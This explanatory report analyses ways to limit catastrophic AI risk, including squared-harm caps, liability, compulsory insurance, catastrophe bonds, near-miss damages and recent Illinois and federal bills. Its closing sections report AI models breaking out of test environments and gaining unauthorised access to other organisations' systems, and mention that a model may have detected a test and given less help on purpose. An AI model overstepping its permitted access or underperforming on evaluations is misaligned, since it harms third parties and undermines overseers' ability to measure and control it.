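A heavier penalty can also reduce the size of the rare, enormous disasters that a gross-harm cap allows. The $1 billion cap at a 1% tail level allows a project with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The strictest limit on average squared harm that still allows this project is 1% × 1², or 0.01, with harm measured in billions of dollars. Under that limit, a disaster with probability d could do at most √(0.01/d) billion dollars of harm.

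| Chance of disaster in a year | Largest harm under the ES cap | Largest harm under the squared-harm limit | Expected harm under the squared-harm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion | $10 billion | $1 million |
| 1 in a million | $10 trillion | $100 billion | $100,000 |

If a disaster is a hundred times less likely, the ES cap allows it to be a hundred times larger, while the squared-harm limit allows it to be only ten times larger. For a $10 trillion disaster, the squared-harm limit would require a probability below 1 in 10 billion, compared with 1 in a million under the ES cap.

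Any project that passes the squared-harm limit also passes the ES cap. The average of a set of losses never exceeds the square root of their average square, so if average squared harm is at most 0.01, the ES at 1% is at most √(0.01/0.01), or $1 billion. The squared-harm limit also allows less routine harm, at most $100 million a year if the harm is certain, compared with $1 billion under the ES cap.

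The new limit nearly removes the reward for asset substitution within the cap. If a developer can pay at most y, a harm of H leaves at most H²/(4y) uncompensated. With amounts in billions of dollars, the average uncompensated harm under the new limit is therefore at most 0.01/(4y) a year. For a developer with $100 billion, that is $25,000 a year, whereas the ES cap allows almost $10 million. A developer with only $1 billion could still leave up to $2.5 million a year uncompensated under the new limit, so limited liability still matters for small firms.

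The limit also changes which precautions are worth most. Halving the harm of a rare disaster now counts as much as cutting its probability by three-quarters, whereas under the ES cap it counted only as much as halving the probability. Developers would have more reason to contain accidents, for instance by running customers' agents on separate systems.

### Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall

Herdegen and Khan looked for a measure that would be closer to ES and just as easy to calculate. Their Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall (LSES) compares ES at every tail level α, after subtracting an allowance that grows as α shrinks, and takes the highest result:

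LSES(X) = max over α of [ES at level α − b(1/α − 1)].

The regulator chooses b, an amount of money, and a smaller b makes the measure stricter. Suppose b is $1 million. A position with a 99.9% chance of gaining $50 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $450 million has an LSES of −$49.5 million. If the trader quadruples the position, the LSES rises to $801 million, while the ES at 1% stays at zero. For the small position, the highest result comes from averaging over all outcomes, but for the large one it comes from the worst 0.1%, where no gains offset the loss.

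Herdegen and Khan prove that an LSES limit prevents traders from increasing their average gain indefinitely in any market with a finite number of assets and no true arbitrage. The limit can fail when traders have an endless supply of ever rarer gambles. Suppose a position gains g with probability 1 − d and loses b/d − g otherwise. If g is larger than b, the position's LSES is b − g, which is negative. The position costs nothing if the market overprices the disaster by a factor of g/b. With b at $1 million and g at $1 billion, that factor is 1,000, and the Black–Scholes model always contains a crash overpriced by at least that much. A trader in that model can therefore defeat an LSES limit, but not a squared-loss limit.

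Applying LSES to gross harm doesn't help much either. If b and the limit are both $10 million, an LSES limit on gross harm is identical to a $10 million limit on expected harm. Like the original cap, it permits a 1% chance of $1 billion, a 1-in-10,000 chance of $100 billion and a 1-in-a-million chance of $10 trillion.

LSES belongs to a family of measures that Matteo Burzoni, Cosimo Munari and Ruodu Wang devised, in which the regulator sets a separate ES cap for each tail level. For AI, the caps might be $1 billion at 1%, $10 billion at 0.01% and $100 billion at one in a million, with others in between. These caps match the disasters that the squared-harm limit allows. This version may be easier to explain to legislators, who could debate each cap without thinking about squared dollars.

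### What heavier penalties cost

Mathematical finance cannot settle how steeply the penalty should rise, so someone has to decide. A squared-harm limit treats a 1-in-10,000 chance of $10 billion in harm and a 1% chance of $1 billion as equally bad, and people may reasonably disagree about whether they are. The rules in the next table all allow a 1% chance of $1 billion in harm and differ only in the power to which they raise harm.

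| Power | Largest harm if certain every year | Largest harm at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected harm) | $10 million | $10 trillion |
| 1.5 | $46 million | $464 billion |
| 2 | $100 million | $100 billion |
| 3 | $215 million | $22 billion |

Raising harm to a higher power makes the limit stricter on rare disasters and more lenient on routine harm. It can also turn the limit into a ban. If the regulator values each life at $10 million, the squared-harm limit allows an annual chance of human extinction of about 1 in 640 quadrillion, compared with 1 in 8 billion under the ES cap. No evidence could show that a project's risk was that low, so a regulator who took the figure literally would have to forbid any project that could conceivably cause extinction, and might prefer to ban such projects explicitly.

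Heavy penalties also cause problems when the probability of harm falls slowly as its size increases. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of doing more than $1 billion of harm, and exceeding any level of harm above that is a thousand times as likely as exceeding a level a hundred times as large. The ES at 1% is $3 billion, but the average squared harm is infinite because larger disasters contribute more and more to it. Running the project at a thousandth of the scale would divide the squared harm in each outcome by a million, but the average would still be infinite.

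The regulator can make the average finite by assuming a maximum possible harm, but the result then depends heavily on that assumption. The project exceeds the squared-harm limit by a factor of about 400 if the maximum is $10 trillion, and about 1,260 if it is $100 trillion. The ES rises only from $2.98 billion to $2.99 billion.

LSES avoids this problem because it is finite whenever the average loss is finite. But Herdegen and Khan show that a measure in the family of separate caps has this property only if its caps rise at least in proportion to 1/α as the tail level α shrinks. When applied to gross harm, caps that rise this fast allow disasters of unlimited size at some constant level of expected harm. A regulator who chooses from this family must therefore accept either infinite measurements for some projects or the same tolerance of rare, enormous disasters that the repair was meant to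 fix.

Finally, heavier penalties are harder on large firms. A developer with a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing $10 billion of harm just meets the squared-harm limit. If it serves ten times as many customers and the possible harm grows tenfold, it must cut the chance of disaster by a factor of 100, to one in a million. A developer at the limit of an ES cap would have to cut the chance only by a factor of ten.

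Artzner and colleagues defended sub-additivity partly because without it a firm might break itself up to escape regulation. Armstrong and Brigo reply that this argument has weakened somewhat since the financial crisis. Breaking up a bank may make the financial system safer, but ten AI companies that use the same flawed model could still fail together. If each reached its squared-harm limit in the same event, their combined average squared harm would be 100 times that of one company, not ten times. To divide an industry-wide limit among developers, a regulator would have to divide its square root, which adds up across firms as ES does.

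## The case for changing liability instead of capping risk

A squared-harm limit makes it harder for a developer's owners to choose a small risk of an enormous disaster, but it doesn't change their incentive to do so. Some legal scholars would rather remove that incentive by making the developer pay for the whole of a catastrophe, or for the whole risk of one. Its owners would then take such disasters into account themselves.

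The earlier project with a 1-in-a-million chance per year of causing $10 trillion in harm is a good test. A developer with $100 billion has an expected liability of only $100,000 a year, and a complete remedy would raise that to the expected harm of $10 million. The table shows how close four proposals would bring expected liability to that amount, assuming insurers and investors charge prices that leave them no profit.

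| Rule | Developer's expected cost per year |
|---|---|
| Liability up to the developer's assets | $100,000 |
| Compulsory insurance, with liability limited to $200 billion | $200,000 |
| Five equally rich developers cover one another's unpaid damages | $100,000, plus $400,000 for its rivals |
| A $5 billion catastrophe bond | $105,000 |
| $990 million in damages for each near miss, with a 1% chance of one per year | $10 million |

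### Making developers liable more often

Even the $100,000 is correct only if the victims would win in court. Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, already applies to AI developers in the United States. But *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes several ways a claim could fail. Victims must prove that the developer's model caused their injuries, and usually also that the developer was careless. If a criminal misused the model, a court may decide that the developer could not have foreseen it. Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability because the damages would be "enormous". If the victims had one chance in four of winning, the developer's expected liability would fall to $25,000.

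Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a model bill that states could adopt to make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Companies that only use or distribute an AI model would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to shift the cost onto them. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those involving modified copies. This would give developers a reason to consider later misuse before publishing.

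Critics worry that strict liability would hold back useful research. A commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI replies that the rule only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That reply is incomplete, because developers don't collect all the benefits they create. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company that pays for all the harm it causes but earns only part of the benefit it creates for society may abandon a project that is worth its risks.

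This dispute makes little difference for the $10 trillion disaster. Strict liability could raise the developer's expected cost from $25,000 to $100,000 but no further, because the developer would have nothing left to pay with.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Insurance could raise the cost above that ceiling. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a scheme modelled on the special liability and insurance rules that Congress created for American nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The scheme would cover events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be strict and exclusive, so victims would claim only from the developer. It would also be limited, and the developer would have to carry insurance.

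Bankruptcy already limits what a developer can be made to pay. Trout would set the legal limit well above what the developer could pay from its own assets, so victims would gain. Trout expects insurance premiums to be prohibitive without a limit, and argues that a limit far above about $200 billion would reduce how much AI work companies do without making them more careful.

If insurance covers liability up to $200 billion, a fair premium for the 1-in-a-million risk is $200,000 a year. This is twice the developer's expected liability without insurance but only 2% of the expected harm. The limit also leaves the owners with an incentive for asset substitution. In the earlier example, they gained $4.9 million a year by replacing the risk of a $100 billion disaster with a smaller risk of a $10 trillion one. With this insurance they would still gain $4.8 million a year, because a fair premium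 would fall by $9.8 million while their earnings would fall by only $5 million.

The scheme does more to counter overconfidence. A developer that wrongly believes the chance of disaster is one in a billion will treat its liability as a cost of $100 a year. The companies that most underestimate the danger are also the most likely to press ahead, a problem known as the winner's curse. An insurer would base its price on its own estimate of the risk, and Trout notes that insurers usually charge extra when they are unsure.

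Insurance also creates moral hazard. An insured developer no longer loses its own assets in a disaster, so if its premium stays the same whatever it does, it has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. The insurer has to counter this by monitoring the developer and adjusting the premium accordingly.

According to Trout, nuclear insurers do watch plants closely. Accidents are too rare for ordinary statistics, so insurers study how one might happen and send specialised engineers to inspect plants. American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on liability cover for harm to outsiders, so a plant owner can't switch to a more lenient insurer. Another insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, belongs to the power companies it covers and requires them to join an industry body that does its own inspections. That body once helped get a power company's chief executive and chief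 operating officer dismissed by telling the board and the federal regulator that the two executives had ignored its warnings.

Trout's 2025 article recommends something similar for AI, in which a single specialised insurer, preferably owned jointly by the leading developers, would cover only catastrophes. The mandate would bar a developer from insuring itself through a company it wholly controls. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, which did not fund the research.

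### Whether insurers could pay, and what they would charge

If the developer had to insure against the full $10 trillion, a fair premium would be $10 million, so its owners would pay for all of the expected harm. But no insurer could pay such a claim. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) warns that an AI catastrophe could exceed the capital of any single insurer and strain even reinsurers, which insure other insurers.

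An insurer that promised more than it could pay would itself be judgment-proof. Its policy would be a tail gamble, because it would collect premiums in nearly every year and go bankrupt in the rare year of a disaster. So it might charge too little, and its customers would then take too many risks. A government would have to either require the insurer to hold enough capital or provide the cover itself. Trout expects governments to take on the risks that private insurers can't.

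A government can charge a premium for a risk of harm that nobody could compensate, and the $10 million would influence the owners even if no fund could pay the victims. But someone has to calculate the premium, and if the true chance is 1 in 10,000 and the insurer or government thinks it is 1 in a million, the premium will be a hundredth of what it should be. A regulator who used the same estimate to set an ES cap would make the same mistake.

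In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, a guest post for the Institute for Law & AI, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers can estimate or reduce many of the most serious AI risks. Their evidence comes from cyber insurance. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers had little data, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

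Cyber insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on questionnaires, partly because brokers and customers disliked more intrusive checks. They based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. Some insurers brought in lawyers after an attack to keep information out of future lawsuits, which reduced the customer's liability without making the next attack less likely. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar behaviour in AI insurance.

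Trout's proposal answers part of this objection. A monopoly insurer with compulsory customers could inspect them thoroughly without losing business to a rival. The nuclear example suggests that this can work, at least for an industry with a few well-understood plants. But a monopoly insurer would have no more AI catastrophes to learn from than competing insurers would. It would need invented scenarios and expert estimates, much like those in Murray and colleagues' method, and the errors in them would carry over into its own estimates of risk.

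### Liability shared among rivals

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a catastrophe costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other developers should be required to cover the rest. Friedman models this on American state funds through which insurers pay a failed insurer's claims. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, estimated from factors such as the computation it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

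Suppose five developers have $100 billion each. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage, according to Friedman. If an AI accident caused the same amount of damage, the responsible developer would pay $100 billion and the other four would pay the remaining $25 billion. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and all five developers together could pay only about 3% of that.

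The 1-in-a-million chance of $10 trillion in harm would still have an expected cost to the developer of $100,000 a year, because it can lose only its own $100 billion. Its four rivals would together have an expected cost of $400,000 a year. The rule therefore adds nothing to the developer's reason for caution, and any extra pressure must come from its rivals. Friedman hopes they would share safety techniques, agree on standards and pay for audits of one another.

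An expected cost of $400,000 a year, spread over four companies, is a weak reason to audit a competitor. The rule would work better for disasters that one developer can't pay for but the industry can. For example, a 1-in-10,000 chance of $500 billion in harm would give the four rivals a combined expected cost of $40 million a year.

Friedman's main concern is that a developer might take more risks if it knew that its rivals would pay. The simplest answer is to make the developer spend everything it has before its rivals owe anything, so that it stands to lose as much as it does now. But bankruptcy could destroy a company that was close to an important safety discovery, or put its technology into worse hands. Friedman therefore considers asking rivals to pay sooner, though this would weaken the developer's incentive to prevent the largest disasters. If it paid only the first $20 billion, its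 expected cost would fall from $100,000 to $20,000. To offset this, Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the developer must repay.

The formula for dividing the bill is a crude measure of AI risk. It uses computation, model size and revenue, which would be the same whether a developer ran one shared system that might fail catastrophically or a hundred separate ones. Rivals would need much more information about each other than the formula uses.

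### Punitive damages for near misses

All these proposals are limited because somebody has to find the money after the disaster. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues for making developers pay earlier, through punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer was risking a much larger one. The damages would reflect the harm that the developer risked but could never have paid for. This would work even for risks of human extinction, after which there would be no court and nobody to compensate. Trout describes the paper as an exception to a literature that had largely ignored catastrophic losses.

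In the example, $9.9 million of the expected annual harm would go uncompensated. Suppose the project also has a 1% chance per year of a near miss, a small accident with the same causes as the catastrophe. If a court awarded $990 million for each near miss, the developer's expected cost would rise by $9.9 million a year to the full $10 million, eliminating the gain from asset substitution.

| Chance of a near miss per year | Damages needed for each one |
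|---|---|
| 1% | $990 million |
| 0.1% | $9.9 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $99 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $990 billion |

The developer can't pay the last amount. With $100 billion, it can bear the full cost of the risk only if near misses are at least 99 times as likely as the disaster. If near misses are less likely than that, limited liability again protects the owners from part of the cost.

Some dangerous failures will probably happen in harmless or minor forms first. AI models have already broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems, as Representative Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office. But a new kind of weapon might work the first time someone uses it, and a model that could cause a catastrophe might do no visible harm beforehand. If near misses become expensive,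 developers also have a reason to prefer projects that produce few of them, even if those projects are just as dangerous and give less warning.

The court would also need to estimate probabilities. If the annual chance of a near miss is 1%, about one near miss in 10,000 would become a disaster, and the correct award is based on that ratio. A jury that put the ratio at one in 1,000 would award ten times too much.

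Developers might respond by searching less for risks. Ramakrishnan argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that fear of lawsuits can discourage AI companies from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society depends on them to find those risks. A near-miss rule would discourage them further if most near misses became known only because the developer reported them. The law could reduce the incentive to hide near misses by requiring reports, punishing concealment and charging less for incidents that a developer discloses promptly.

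### Catastrophe bonds

Financial markets already carry some risks that are too large for ordinary insurers. Investors in a catastrophe bond put money into a fund that holds it in safe assets. They receive high interest, but if a specified disaster happens, such as a major hurricane, the fund pays out some or all of their money to cover the damage. AI Frontiers proposes catastrophe bonds for AI developers.

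The proposal assumes that a bond would lose an average of 2% of its value a year, equivalent to a 1-in-50 annual chance of a total loss. Investors usually want several times the expected loss, especially for unfamiliar risks, so the developer would pay between 10% and 14% a year. If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of between $350 million and $500 million. The market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, according to AI Frontiers.

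A $5 billion fund would cover 0.05% of a $10 trillion disaster, and a fair price for its share of the 1-in-a-million risk would be $5,000 a year. Developers would pay far more than that in interest, but mainly to cover the risk of more likely disasters. Investors can't lose more than the $5 billion, so they have no reason to charge more for a $10 trillion disaster than for a $5 billion one.

Interest payments could still encourage safer behaviour if they fell when a developer took better precautions. AI Frontiers suggests tying them to an independent safety index, based on audits and tests of dangerous capabilities. Bond prices would also show a regulator how outside investors judge AI risk. If a developer could not sell the bonds at a plausible price, that would be a warning. But the price would not be a probability, because it would include a large reward to investors for holding bonds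 that lose money just when AI shares would probably fall.

The bond contract has to define in advance what counts as a disaster. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. The contract could instead pay after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources. That would be quick, but a different kind of catastrophe might not trigger payment, and the event might occur without a catastrophe. The contract could also pay when AI losses across the industry pass a set total. This avoids arguments over whose model was responsible, but it makes each developer's conduct matter less. AI Frontiers suggests combining methods, for example by setting money aside after a measurable failure and releasing it once a court confirms liability. None of these methods would help with a disaster that the people who wrote the contract had not imagined.

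### Whether tort law should come second

Van der Merwe and colleagues regard rules made in advance as the obvious supplement to liability for catastrophes whose damage would exceed a company's assets. They also think a government that had to choose between administrative regulation and tort law for frontier AI should probably choose regulation. Lawsuits can take years or decades, most end in a settlement that sets no precedent, and a company that underestimates its risks also underestimates its liability. Ramakrishnan goes further and calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse" because of its effect on disclosure.

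Van der Merwe and colleagues nevertheless want tort law to remain in force once regulation is in place. Courts can judge a new danger that no rule anticipated, and an industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. A company that meets the regulatory minimum can still lose a lawsuit, so it has a reason to do more. Breaking a safety rule is also strong evidence of negligence, so a company that breaks one is more likely to have to pay damages.

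Schwarcz and Wolff would put reporting first. They approve of California's decision to make SB 53 a transparency law because incident reports would help insurers and governments learn which precautions work. They admit that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers. Their evidence counts more strongly against leaving catastrophic risk to the insurance market than against making a developer pay for harm it can afford, since a court can assess actual damage without a forecast.

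### Illinois SB 3444

Lawmakers disagree about whether developers should pay more or less for catastrophes. In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) in the Illinois General Assembly as SB 3444. It would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

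To qualify for protection, the developer could not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It also had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its safety assessments. A developer with such a protocol could meet these conditions by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. A developer that was careless but not reckless would have kept its protection, and the protocol did not have to limit the probability of a disaster.

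This changes the owners' payoff more than bankruptcy does. The next table assumes a developer with $100 billion that meets the conditions and would otherwise be liable.

| Harm covered by the bill | Payment without the shield | Payment with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 0 |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | 0 |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | 0 |

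With the shield, the owners would be better off if an accident did $1 billion of harm than if it did $0.9 billion. A developer that could contain a $5 billion accident to $500 million would owe $500 million if it did and nothing if it didn't. Deliberately letting an accident grow might count as reckless, but failing to invest in containment years earlier would be harder to punish. The shield would remove the financial reward for choosing a $10 trillion disaster over a $100 billion one, but only because the developer would pay nothing for either.

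The journalist Camryn Cutinello reported that the bill was an OpenAI initiative. In April 2026 a company spokesperson said that approaches like it reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). OpenAI also told legislators that it wanted a federal framework instead of inconsistent state rules. The bill would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

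Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law usually does not require proof that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities acted with intent or recklessness, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Weil said that developers would get near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. Like the bill's supporters, Trout wants to limit liability, but Trout's limit is higher than the developer's assets and comes with insurance, whereas the shield would reduce liability to zero.

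SB 3444 never left committee. The Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to the legislature's record, *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. It requires large developers to write plans for reducing risk and to have independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that legislators amended the bill to clarify that it creates no civil liability. The new law therefore gives victims no new grounds to sue, but it also does not include SB 3444's liability shield.

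### The SAFE AI Act

Proposals in Congress would instead make it easier to hold AI developers liable. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In November, Jacobs published an outline of the SAFE AI Act with fellow Democrat Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. The discussion draft that followed would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

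That could cover a model that breaks out of a test and attacks another company, without requiring the victim to show that anyone intended the attack. But liability alone would still cost the developer at most $100,000 a year for the $10 trillion disaster.

The draft combines liability with direct regulation. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of three major AI bills in Congress, but criticise the 18-month delay before most of its measures would take effect. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders almost immediately. As of early December 2026, none of the three bills had become law.

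### Liability and a cap together

Liability and a gross-harm cap mostly complement each other, because they work best on different sizes of disaster. When a developer can pay for the damage, liability lets it use its own knowledge of the risk, and a court only has to measure the harm that occurred. Liability also rewards precautions that the cap does not demand. A $1 billion cap at a 1% tail level does not require a developer whose expected shortfall is $0.5 billion to reduce its risk, but under liability the developer would still save money by preventing an accident.

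Regulators have to rely more on the cap for harm that exceeds the developer's assets. To discourage the rarest and largest disasters in particular, they would have to add a heavier penalty, such as the squared-harm limit, for harm above the insured amount.

The two would be closer substitutes if developers paid an accurate price for the whole tail. Owners who had to pay $10 million a year for the risk would reject the project if it earned them less than that. A net ES cap could still fail to stop them from enlarging a profitable gamble, as Baggiani and colleagues' risky-bond example shows, but each enlargement would be worth more than its expected harm. Society might still want a limit because it dislikes one very large loss more than many small losses with the same expected total.

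A law can also substitute a cap for liability by giving immunity to any developer that obeys the cap. A developer could then take as much risk as the cap allows and owe its victims nothing. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that conditional immunity weakens the incentive to do more than the law requires and could freeze safety practices while people still know little about AI safety.

If a regulator combines a cap with compulsory insurance, it should not subtract insurance payments from harm when it calculates ES. A $200 billion policy changes who pays for the first $200 billion of damage, but the total damage is the same. If the payments offset harm in the calculation, a developer could stay under the cap while risking a larger disaster by buying more insurance.

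## Whether the regulator's model misses the developer's gambles

A $1 billion cap on the expected shortfall of gross harm keeps expected harm below $1 billion a year only if the regulator's probabilities are right. These come from a model that gives each possible outcome a probability and an amount of harm. A developer knows its own systems better than the regulator does, and it chooses its projects. If it can profit from projects whose dangers the model omits or underrates, it can obey the cap and still expose the public to far more risk than the regulator intended.

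### How much an underestimate matters

Suppose a project has a 0.1% chance per year of doing $100 billion of harm. The table shows the expected shortfall a regulator would calculate at a tail level of 1%, for different estimates of that chance.

| Regulator's estimate | ES of gross harm | Likely profit needed for a net ES of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (correct) | $10 billion | $11.1 billion |
| 0.01% | $1 billion | $1.01 billion |
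| 0.001% | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the correct estimate, the project's expected shortfall is $10 billion, ten times a $1 billion cap on gross harm. The project would pass if the estimate were ten times too low. Under a net cap of zero, the same error would cut the profit the developer needs to pass from $11.1 billion to about $1 billion.

A general bound follows from a formula that Armstrong and Brigo used when they searched option prices for ES-arbitrage. The ES of a loss L at tail level p is the smallest value, over all numbers a, of

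a + (1/p) × E[max(L − a, 0)].

Suppose the true probability of every outcome is at most m times the regulator's estimate. Since max(L − a, 0) is never negative, its true average is at most m times the average in the regulator's model. For every a, therefore,

a + (1/p) × E_true[max(L − a, 0)] ≤ a + (m/p) × E_model[max(L − a, 0)].

Minimizing the left side gives the true ES at tail level p, and minimizing the right side gives the model's ES at tail level p/m. So the true ES at p never exceeds the model's ES at p/m.

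A regulator who suspects that its probabilities are up to ten times too low can therefore calculate ES at 0.1% instead of 1% and leave the cap at $1 billion. Dividing a gross-harm cap by ten would give the same protection but would be needlessly strict about routine harm. It would block a developer that is certain to cause $200 million of harm every year, even though the regulator cannot have underestimated the probability of harm it already treats as certain.

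Under a gross-harm cap, a tenfold error in the probabilities lets through at most ten times the intended ES. If the regulator also underestimates the size of every harm by a factor of ten, the true ES can be a hundred times the cap. Under a net cap, a tenfold error in the probabilities alone can let through an ES of any size. The position that gains b with probability 99.9% and loses 9b otherwise has an ES of zero in the regulator's model. If the loss really has a probability of 1%, the ES is 9b, and b can be any amount.

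The bound fails when the regulator assigns zero probability to an outcome that can happen, because no value of m is then large enough. A project whose only danger is an omitted outcome has a measured ES of zero at any scale, so even a gross-harm cap gives no protection. A squared-harm limit would also fail, since the regulator would calculate it from the same model.

A regulator can make almost the same mistake without leaving out any type of accident. Suppose a hundred companies use the same AI system, and each has a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs $1 billion. Expected harm is $1 billion a year whether or not the failures are connected. If they are independent, the ES at 1% is about $4.4 billion. If a single flaw would make all hundred fail together, it is $100 billion. A model that assumes independence gives that joint failure a probability of one in 10²⁰⁰.

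Even a model that is right on average may be wrong about the projects that developers choose. Imagine 100 possible projects, each of which the regulator thinks has a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing $100 billion of harm. Ninety of them are actually harmless, and the other ten have a 1-in-1,000 chance. The regulator's average is correct, and by its estimates every project just meets the $1 billion cap. But if the ten dangerous projects earn more because they skip slow precautions, developers will choose them for the higher profits, even without knowing about the danger, and each has a true ES of $10 billion.

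### How well anyone can estimate AI harm

Cybercrime is probably the easiest of the major AI risks to measure, because it happens constantly, but the estimate of $500 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues start from has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. In a review, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti produced that estimate by scaling up one survey of British businesses and another of Americans, and comparing the results with worldwide spending on cybersecurity. The figure includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024.

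The estimate of $68 billion in added harm from public access to Mythos Preview is proportional to that starting point, so the interval alone gives it a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. Even at the bottom of the range, the added harm still exceeds $1 billion. But Anterola and colleagues don't think their figures can settle whether giving access only to vetted customers would be acceptable.

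The other inputs are weaker. Anterola and colleagues chose the baseline figures for ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, so the split between common and sophisticated attacks is a modelling choice. They did not base their estimates of how far each form of release restricts criminals' access on measurements. They assume that AI adds attacks in proportion to the number criminals already attempt, which could greatly underestimate the increase if AI systems can run whole attacks by themselves. They also treat the types of attack as separate, although stolen passwords can lead to a ransomware attack.

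These are also single figures, but an expected-shortfall cap needs a probability for each amount of harm. Anterola and colleagues have not yet run the simulation that would produce a range.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to give any numerical estimate for biological weapons. In cybersecurity, researchers can observe how often criminals attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they cause, so they can eventually correct a bad estimate. They can observe none of these for sophisticated biological attacks. Experts can still give their opinions, but there is no record to check them against.

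Experiments have not settled how much language models help attackers. A RAND study from 2024 found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without the language models of the time. In later trials by Anthropic, participants who used its models scored 1.82 times and then 1.97 times as high as those without them, but a newer model seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues warn that the samples were small and that the drop might be noise. The newer model might also have detected the test and given less help.

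The structure of a model can cause errors too. If every stage of an attack must succeed, one very difficult stage keeps the overall probability low. But suppose an attacker can complete that stage in any of three independent ways, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance of completing it is then about 27%, so a model that includes only one of these ways would understate the probability of the whole attack by a factor of about 2.7.

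Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of attacks puts an upper limit on the baseline risk, but that limit is high. At the usual 95% confidence level, thirty years without an attack are consistent with an annual probability of up to 9.5%. The limit also reflects a period when attackers had less help from AI.

Some dangers have no estimate of any kind. Anterola and colleagues think it is not yet feasible to model the harm from AI that automates AI research, because nothing like it has happened before. An AI model would cross their speed-based threshold if it made AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for harms that spread gradually through society, such as disruption of the labour market. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people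 might misuse their systems. A regulator that builds an ES model from this material will almost certainly omit something, and would need separate rules for the dangers it knows it can't model.

### Harm that arises in testing

Events in 2026 exposed one such gap. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered another company's systems. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case.

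In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which a model that had deliberately been given internet access took unauthorised actions during one of the Institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). So the problem was not confined to one faulty test environment.

A risk model limited to released products would count none of this harm. The cybersecurity model of Anterola and colleagues estimates how much damage criminals do with an AI model they can reach, so keeping the AI model inside the company looks safest. They find that this is the only arrangement clearly within their acceptable range. But the companies' own tests caused the incidents, with no criminal involved. Anthropic had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do. It says the safeguards on its released products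 would have blocked the behaviour, so in this respect the models were more dangerous inside the company than outside it.

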